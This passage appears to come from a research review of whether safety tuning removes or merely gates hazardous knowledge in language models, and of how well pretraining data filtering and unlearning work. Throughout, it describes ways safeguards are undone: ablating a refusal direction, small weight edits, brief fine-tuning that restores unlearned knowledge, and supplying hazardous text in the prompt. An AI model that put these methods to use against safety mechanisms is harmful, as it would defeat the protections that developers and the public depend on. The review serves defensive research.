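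In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, which helps show whether the novices failed for lack of practical skill or because of bad advice. They found that incorrect advice was common, so a lack of hands-on experience was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including correct recommendations on assembling DNA where a mid-2025 model had been wrong. The trial's result should therefore not reassure anyone about current models. But because better advice doesn't remove the need for hands-on experience, only another laboratory trial could show whether novices would now finish more often.

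## What safety tuning changes inside a model

Researchers can't fully tell from a model's answers whether safety tuning removed its hazardous knowledge or only blocked access to it. With open weights, they can also examine the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Each layer of the network updates the list, and the model turns the last layer's version into probabilities for the next token. To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a linear probe, which is a simple formula

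$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

that predicts some property $y$ from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden state carries information about that property.

Gating and removal lead to different predictions about what researchers should find.

| Test | If tuning gated the knowledge | If tuning removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the hidden states | Works about as well as in the base model | Works no better than in a model that never had the knowledge |
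| Restoring the ability | Takes a small change or a little training | Takes about as much training as teaching it for the first time |
| Comparing predictions with the base model | They differ mainly where the model starts to refuse | They differ wherever the text depends on the lost knowledge |

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the predictions of base and tuned models one token at a time. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

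On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried facts usually ranked first in both models. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results, and the two models in each pair differed less as the answer went on.

These figures make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was given the chat model's earlier words at each step. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions. If the base model were writing alone, a different choice at the first of these could lead to a different text or to no answer. The comparison also can't show how tuning affected hazardous knowledge, since a refusal doesn't contain the withheld information.

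Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, got around this problem by comparing the models' predictions on harmful answers that another model had written. They used 330 harmful requests and measured the difference at token $k$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)},$$

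where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and both probabilities depend on the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose, to simplify, that the next token can only begin a refusal or something else. If the tuned model gives the refusal a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.0. If the tuned model gives two options for a later token 50% each and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

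For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the tuned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two were close. This is consistent with tuning gating harmful knowledge. If tuning had removed that knowledge, the predictions should have differed in the body of the answer, where the harmful details are.

The first few words also had a large effect on the base models. Llama 2's base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who start to refuse usually go on refusing, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety tuning can therefore make a model much safer just by making it likely to start with a refusal.

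Qi and colleagues think that standard training encourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals rarely write one that begins with harmful advice and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized. The resulting refusals can be very uniform. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses.

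The evidence for gating here is incomplete, because an average over many tokens could hide the loss of a few important ones. In a long technical answer, most words follow from grammar and the preceding text, and two models could make the same predictions for all of these even if one had lost a crucial quantity. Qi and colleagues also chose requests covering many kinds of misuse, so the comparison didn't test specialist knowledge.

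Newer training methods can affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with standard DPO. At tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses, the staged method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. This suppression is still compatible with gating, since the model may still contain the information while giving it a low probability. But the result means that a close match between tuned and base models after the first few tokens results from particular training methods, and recent models may not show it.

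### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. According to the hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use when answering users. Zhou and colleagues had obtained a good assistant by tuning a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, too few to teach it many new facts.

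Lin and colleagues then gave base models a general instruction and three examples of well-written answers, and compared the models' responses with those of tuned models on 1,000 varied requests. The strongest base models matched or outperformed Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, so a few examples were enough to bring out abilities that the base models already had.

The hypothesis claims both that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning changes little, but the first claim could be true even if the second is false. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that the ability to reason step by step may be less superficial. It also reviews earlier work in which prompting alone did not close the gap between base and tuned models on reasoning tasks.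 Developers now train models on far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples after pretraining, and they use this training to teach long reasoning and tool use as well as style.

If this objection is right, a reasoning model might be better than its base model at combining hazardous facts into a plan, even if both know the same facts. Its safety tuning could still be shallow, because the depth of one kind of training doesn't determine the depth of another. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of how chat models from 2023 learned to converse and refuse than as an account of tuning in general.

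### How preference training reduces toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced a change in behaviour to particular parts of GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron activates in response to certain hidden states and adds its own fixed pattern to them, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

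The researchers trained a probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose patterns most resembled what the probe had learned. Some promoted swearwords and others insults. Cancelling the pattern of one of these neurons lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, stopping after about 6,000 pairs, when further training no longer helped. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' patterns hardly changed. Many small adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the hidden states so that they activated these neurons less strongly. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. A small change to the trained model brought its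 score back up to 0.458, slightly above its score before training.

Later work confirmed that the toxic neurons stay in place but found that they matter much less than Lee and colleagues had thought. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models. They then took each model as it was before DPO and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels, changing nothing else. If lower activity in these neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it.

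| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only the toxic neurons adjusted | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

Most of DPO's effect came from slight changes in activity across all the neurons. After tuning, a little over half contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues adjusted all the neurons that contributed less, they reproduced about 85% to 120% of DPO's effect. Toxicity in these models is therefore spread across many neurons, so deleting a few would probably not remove it.

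Both studies found that the weights barely moved, which is partly what the training is designed to achieve. Preference training usually rewards good responses while penalising departures from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, a common objective is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{tuned model} \,\|\, \text{starting model}),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the two models closer together. DPO contains the same penalty in another form. Erasing a large body of knowledge would change the model's predictions on many texts and incur the penalty each time, whereas avoiding harmful responses to certain requests costs less.

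However, small weight changes don't prove that knowledge survived. In GPT-2, such changes cut the toxicity score by more than half, so they might also disrupt a stored fact. The toxicity came back easily, which is stronger evidence for gating, but this evidence concerns a habit of style in a small model that had never been an assistant. A long technical procedure depends on many separate details, some of which training might permanently damage, whereas swearing takes only a few common words.

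### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied abilities simple enough to follow exactly. In one experiment, they trained small models to count how often certain letters appeared in a string, then trained them further to count only the letter *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. A model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s, which it had already been trained to do, and adding one.

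When models that had rarely practised counting *b* were trained to do it, they seemed to lose the ability to report the number of *a*s, but probes could still find that number in their hidden states. After the gentler forms of training, disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small change on top of an otherwise intact ability a "wrapper". Stronger training altered the underlying ability more, so a wrapper isn't the only possible outcome.

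A second experiment used small language models that wrote simple children's stories. The researchers trained the models to stop writing stories with plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They also trained a control model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. The control matters because retraining can teach a model a new ability rather than recover an old one. Two of the six tuned models had dropped to the control's starting rate of twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during training.

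| Training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to avoid twists, one version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Tuned to avoid twists, another version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, with no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The tuned models recovered faster, which suggests that they had kept something the control never had. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, which shows that this much training could create the ability to write twists. Testing the tuned models only after 3,000 steps would therefore not have shown whether they had the ability all along.

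The percentages are probably rough, since all but one of the 28 in the full results match a whole number of stories out of 16. The difference between 56% and 31% may be four stories. The tuned models' prediction error on stories with twists is more convincing evidence. It fell sharply within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached.

### Reading facts and refused answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to read refused answers from hidden states. They asked three chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters for figures that the models often refused to give, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They got around the refusals and recorded the models' answers. They then gave each model a harmless sentence that only mentioned the country or occupation, and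 trained probes to predict the recorded answers from the model's hidden states.

For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and recorded answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Probes trained on the base versions sometimes worked nearly as well on the chat versions. This suggests that tuning left the relevant parts of the hidden states mostly unchanged, as expected under gating. The probes transferred less well for questions about politicians and invented people.

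These results show that a chat model has the information to produce an answer it refuses to give, but they don't show that the answer is true or that the model had stored it. Many of the questions have no reliable answer. A probe might predict a model's guess about a country's average IQ from general information about the country's wealth, even if the model had never learned a figure. The researchers suspected that models sometimes made up answers to particular prompts. A model can more easily reconstruct a prejudice from broad associations than the exact details of a dangerous procedure.

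In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied plain facts using pairs of true and false statements, such as that Paris is in France and that Seattle is in France. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one of its hidden states with the matching one from the true statement. If the model then judged the false statement to be true, that part of the network must have carried the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the model handled each kind of fact.

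The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning apparently kept the base model's ways of representing facts usable and added new ones. The facts tested concerned cities, numbers and translations, which no developer would try to suppress, so safety tuning could still damage the dangerous facts it targets. Large accidental losses of knowledge are unlikely, though, given these results and the nearly unchanged WMDP scores of tuned models.

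### The refusal direction

If knowledge mostly stays in place, something else in the network must determine whether a model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a strong candidate, the refusal direction, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a hidden state, and the closer a hidden state is to that pattern, the higher its value along the direction. The value along the refusal direction is high when a model is about to refuse and low when it is about to help.

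Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They also showed that it helps cause refusals. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one warned that yoga could be dangerous. If removing a single direction turns refusals into answers, the models must still be able to answer, though this alone doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

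*Base LLMs refuse too* found that the same signal carried over from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B to their base versions. Adding the signal made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it almost stopped them from refusing. The researchers concluded that tuning had strengthened a mechanism that these models had already learned in pretraining.

LLaMA 1 7B gave a less consistent result. The chat model's signal could produce refusals in the base model, but suppressing it did not stop the base model's own refusals. When the base model refused, it often claimed incompetence instead of objecting to the request, so these refusals may depend on a different mechanism. The difference may also be due to LLaMA 1's lower ability rather than the lack of chatbot text in its training data.

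Du and colleagues found a larger difference between base and tuned models when they tried the transfer in the opposite direction, from base to chat. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Interfering with its own refusal signal nearly eliminated the refusals, but interfering with the signal from the base model only lowered the rate to 95%. They report that transfer was also limited in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the two families where the other study had found a shared mechanism.

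The two findings can both be right. Tuning may build on the base model's mechanism and add to it. The chat model's signal would then work in the base model, but the base model's signal would miss much of what controls refusal in the chat model. The base model's signal may also be harder to identify, since Llama 3.1's base version refused only 21% of the harmful requests. Either way, tuning probably does more than turn up an existing signal. Du and colleagues also identified a direction that tracks whether a statement is true, and it was nearly the same before and after tuning. The refusal signals changed far more, as would be expected if tuning works by gating.

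### Several signals for refusal, and a separate one for harm

More recent work has found that one direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, summarises a 2025 paper by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

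Steering a model along any of the 11 directions nevertheless changed how often it refused by a similar amount. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core that produces refusals and have additional parts that affect the style of those refusals. If so, Arditi and colleagues may have found a reliable way to act on that core without describing the whole mechanism. The separate direction for inability also fits LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence.

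A model's recognition of harm seems to be partly independent of its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the end of a user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those slightly later, at the markers before the model's reply, clustered by whether the model would refuse. The two groupings didn't always match. *Minionese* reports that a model can still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

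*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers more easily the further the model had written. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was weak in the text of the answer itself. A model may therefore have information about harm that has little influence on what it writes next.

Because recognising harm and refusing are separate, a model that helps with a harmful request may still have recognised the harm, so teaching it more about what is harmful might not help. A developer could also use the model's internal recognition of harm as a separate safeguard, at least when the developer controls how people run the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave that safeguard out.

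### When failed recovery is evidence of removal

Easy recovery is good evidence that tuning gated an ability, especially if a control model takes much longer to learn it. Failed recovery is weaker evidence of removal. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that tuning gated or removed a piece of knowledge. The chosen method recovers gated knowledge 60% of the time and, by guessing or relearning, appears to recover removed knowledge 5% of the time. The probability of gating after a success is

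$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.05} \approx 92\%,$$

and after a failure it is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.95} \approx 30\%.$$

If five independent methods all failed, the probability of gating would drop to about 1%. In practice, methods often share the same weaknesses, so five failures may provide little more evidence than one. A linear probe can also miss knowledge that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

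It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the largest current models. Apart from a few of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, nearly all the models in these studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and most date from 2024 or earlier. The studies looked at insults, letter counts, story twists, social statistics and ordinary facts, and none traced detailed knowledge of biological, chemical or cyber weapons through the network. Gating remains the better-supported explanation for hazardous knowledge, but the evidence is indirect and combines these internal findings with test scores.

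To show convincingly that tuning had removed hazardous knowledge, researchers would need a control like the one Jain and colleagues used for plot twists. They would train a second model in the same way but without the hazardous material, then measure how quickly each model learned it. If the tuned model learned no faster than the control, even with the best available methods, they would have good reason to think the knowledge was gone.

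## Removing hazardous knowledge by data filtering and unlearning

Safety tuning seems to leave most hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, so developers need another method to remove it. Data filtering takes the relevant text out of the pretraining corpus, so the model never learns from it. Unlearning trains an existing model to lose hazardous knowledge it has already learned. It takes much less compute than filtering, which requires pretraining a new model from scratch, but researchers have repeatedly found that unlearned knowledge comes back.

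### A filter for biology

One of the fullest public accounts of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released in August 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. Their corpus contained more than 400 million documents, so they began with a test that took little compute, searching each document for 6,178 biological terms that a language model had extracted from papers collected by the WMDP team. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then assessed the rest, and the researchers removed any scoring above a set threshold.

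The word search found 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers used the classifier to recover some of the harmless ones. In the strictest version of the filter, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

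The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they repeated a little text to replace what the filter had removed. The table shows the models' scores on the two stricter versions of WMDP's biology test, Robust and Verified Cloze, where random guessing would score 25%. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

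| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Robust | Verified Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Word search | Word search | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Word search | Word search and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Word search and classifier | Word search and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Word search and classifier | Word search | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

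All the filtered models scored close to chance on Verified Cloze, but on Robust they kept 50% to 65% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They may have retained some knowledge, or they may have been good at spotting likely answers, which Verified Cloze makes harder by hiding the other options. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The best filtered model gained 1.8 points, but nearly all of that came from a single reading test, so filtering probably didn't make it more capable.

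Even without filtering, the model learned little of the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.63% on Robust. The researchers trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full biology test, and used the rest of their budget for other filters. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can stop a weak model from learning a modest amount of biology. A stronger model trained on far more text might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

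The researchers also tried training a filtered model on false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to replace than missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and added the results to the final stage of training. This often raised the model's score, perhaps because even false text about biology contained enough about the subject to improve the model's guesses.

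### Filters at AI companies

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it cost too much to run on a whole corpus. The researchers tried using it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, but the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained without a filter. They suspect the reason is that the model-written documents they had used to compare the classifiers were unlike real pretraining text.

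The small classifier worked better alone. It reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

The model therefore kept two-thirds of its already small advantage over guessing. Since a model can guess many WMDP answers without knowing the subject, it is hard to say how much knowledge the experiment measured. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether further training could undo the effect.

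OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had removed harmful content from the pretraining data of these open-weight models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o. Several other large developers had mentioned filtering by then, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributed this secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

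Filtering for weapons knowledge is still not universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing adult content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, but lists filters for individual harms as future work. The Chinese company Moonshot reportedly filtered data to limit a new Kimi model's hacking ability. In the forum posts collected as *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. The discussion under the posts describes Moonshot's results on its own tests as weak.

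Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and that the data for ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities. Nobody knows how well an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data would have performed, so this result doesn't show how much protection the filter gave.

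### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that drops whole documents removes harmless sentences along with hazardous ones, and it leaves hazardous sentences in documents that pass. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2 was trained on English web pages but learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore labelled individual tokens. In its simplest form, their method changes the pretraining formula to

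$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a token on the unwanted subject and 1 for any other. The model still reads the unwanted tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. In a stricter form, a blank marker also replaces each unwanted token, so the model never sees it.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology. They measured how much computation an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, it needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the stricter form of token filtering and about 1/30 to match document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering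 slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. The computation used for the models spanned only about a factor of 100, so the estimate extends the trend well below the smallest unfiltered model. The figure is also based on how well the models predict text, not on how well they answer questions. Claude judged token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, a large drop but far smaller than 7,000-fold.

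*Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model learned from which text, gives another reason to work at this level, because much of the knowledge seems to come from a small part of the text. The paper trained a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on biosecurity papers and estimated how much each token had taught it. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's prediction error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

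### How unlearning works

Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU trains a model on hazardous text and ordinary text at once. If $\mathbf{h}$ is a hidden state in one layer of the model, training minimises

$$\left\| \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(\text{hazardous}) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2 + \alpha \left\| \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(\text{ordinary}) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(\text{ordinary}) \right\|^2.$$

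The first term pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, so that later layers receive noise. The second keeps the hidden states for ordinary text as they were. The constant $c$ sets the size of the random target, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Circuit breaking, the method that *Deep Ignorance* used for comparison, is similar. It trains the model until its hidden states for hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones, while leaving those for ordinary text alone. It works well as measured by test scores. It lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions more than filtering did, though filtering lowered them slightly more on Verified Cloze.

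Both methods reward the model for processing hazardous text badly, but neither includes a term that measures whether a fact remains in the weights. The model could therefore learn to scramble the text in its early layers while its later layers still store the hazardous knowledge.

The word "unlearning" is now also used for methods that don't change the model's weights. Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *ICCU* that methods that do change them often suppress behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Their system writes rules from the material to be forgotten and refuses questions that match a rule. It refused 93% to 97% of WMDP questions and only about 3% of questions from a general exam. This could be useful to a company that runs its own model, but it only gates access to the knowledge, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the rules.

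### Further training as a test of removal

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed tests to distinguish whether a model had recovered unlearned knowledge or learned it again. Researchers now cite their work as evidence that unlearning usually leaves the information in the model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that by 2025, others had undone the existing safeguards with several hundred training steps or fewer.

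Filtered models never had most of the knowledge, so they can serve the same role as the models in Jain and colleagues' experiment that had never seen a plot twist. *Deep Ignorance* trained filtered models and circuit-broken models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models improved, but O'Brien reports that they stayed well below the unfiltered model. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

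A second experiment gives clearer evidence about unlearning. The researchers trained the same models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. These articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models about biological threats, so the models must have had that knowledge already.

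Rathi and Radford found the same pattern for RMU. Their RMU model began with a much higher prediction error on medical text than the filtered models, so at first it seemed to contain the least medical knowledge. When they trained the models on medical papers, its error dropped almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. The table shows how much of this training each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match an unfiltered one.

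| Method | Medical text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, tokens visible | 3 |
| Token filtering, tokens replaced | 13 |

Document filtering lasted only one and a half times as long as unlearning, far short of the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and what counts as recovery, so they don't contradict each other outright. Medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous biology, and a document filter probably leaves more of it behind. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the tenfold figure as a general property of filtering.

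Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they needed less additional training to catch up, as a share of their pretraining. The protection from RMU weakened faster with model size than the protection from filtering did.

Developers may be able to make the effects of filtering last longer by adding unlearning during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the pretraining corpus and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the model to make medical text less probable. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Unlearning seems to work better during pretraining than afterwards, at least on this measure of text prediction.

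Even the strongest result in *Deep Ignorance* shows a barrier that is modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, because assembling the WMDP material took experts and a lot of money, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to collect. That may be right for unpublished techniques, but it is less reassuring for knowledge spread across the open scientific literature.

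### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using hazardous information in its prompt. In the 1,000-question test that *Deep Ignorance* introduced, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself.

Circuit breaking helped with this problem because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever the text's source. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking had the best overall protection. But none of the models, including these, withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

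In 2025 the researchers played down the risk in a footnote, arguing that a person who could give a model the right documents could also read them without it. The study of novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues offers some support, because models gave no advantage on the one task where both groups already had the relevant paper. O'Brien no longer finds the argument convincing, and wrote in autumn 2026 that it had relied too much on the chatbots of the previous year. He knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, so a model that can act on a document may be much more useful than the document alone.

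O'Brien now thinks that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic, and that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He would prefer models that can neither learn hazardous material nor reason about it when someone supplies it, but says that nobody yet knows how to build them.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be an advantage. A company could give trusted scientists a filtered model with access to a restricted database, and withhold the database from everyone else.

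### Why toxic text may be different

Filtering seems to work less well for toxic text. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that leaving harmful text out of pretraining could make a safety-tuned model easier to attack in some ways. Training on less toxic text made models less toxic, but it also made it harder to teach them how to respond to toxic requests. Both groups suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

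*Deep Ignorance* proposes that this applies to tendencies, not precise knowledge. A model needs no rare information to insult someone, since the words and the attitude appear all over the web and a filter can't remove them completely. The details of a laboratory method come from a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't supply those details even if it doesn't refuse. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models from Maini's project and found that the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting further training.

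Rathi and Radford tested whether missing knowledge makes refusals harder to teach. They trained chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with the stricter form of token filtering refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse notably more ordinary questions. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so filtering doesn't always make refusals easier to teach.

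They suggest that the token-filtered model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar, while a model trained on little toxic text has still learned all the words in it and has to assess how someone is using them. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed several subjects would have trouble making a model refuse some of them and discuss the others. The distinction between tendencies and knowledge fits the results so far, but it rests on comparing separate studies. An experiment that filtered both kinds of text from the same corpus would test it better.

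### Objections to filtering

The knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines, so even a filter that works perfectly removes useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filters did most of their damage in chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* reported small losses on general tests, but those tests only reach about the level of a university course, so they don't show how well a filtered model would answer a virologist's much more advanced questions.

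Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one possible compromise, a method called GRAM that Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a removable group of neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model is pretrained on virology text, only the virology neurons change. The developer can delete them for the public and keep them for vetted laboratories, so one training run with four sensitive subjects gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the neurons reduced knowledge about as much as filtering did, and in a separate test the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore with further training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and the tests measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks.

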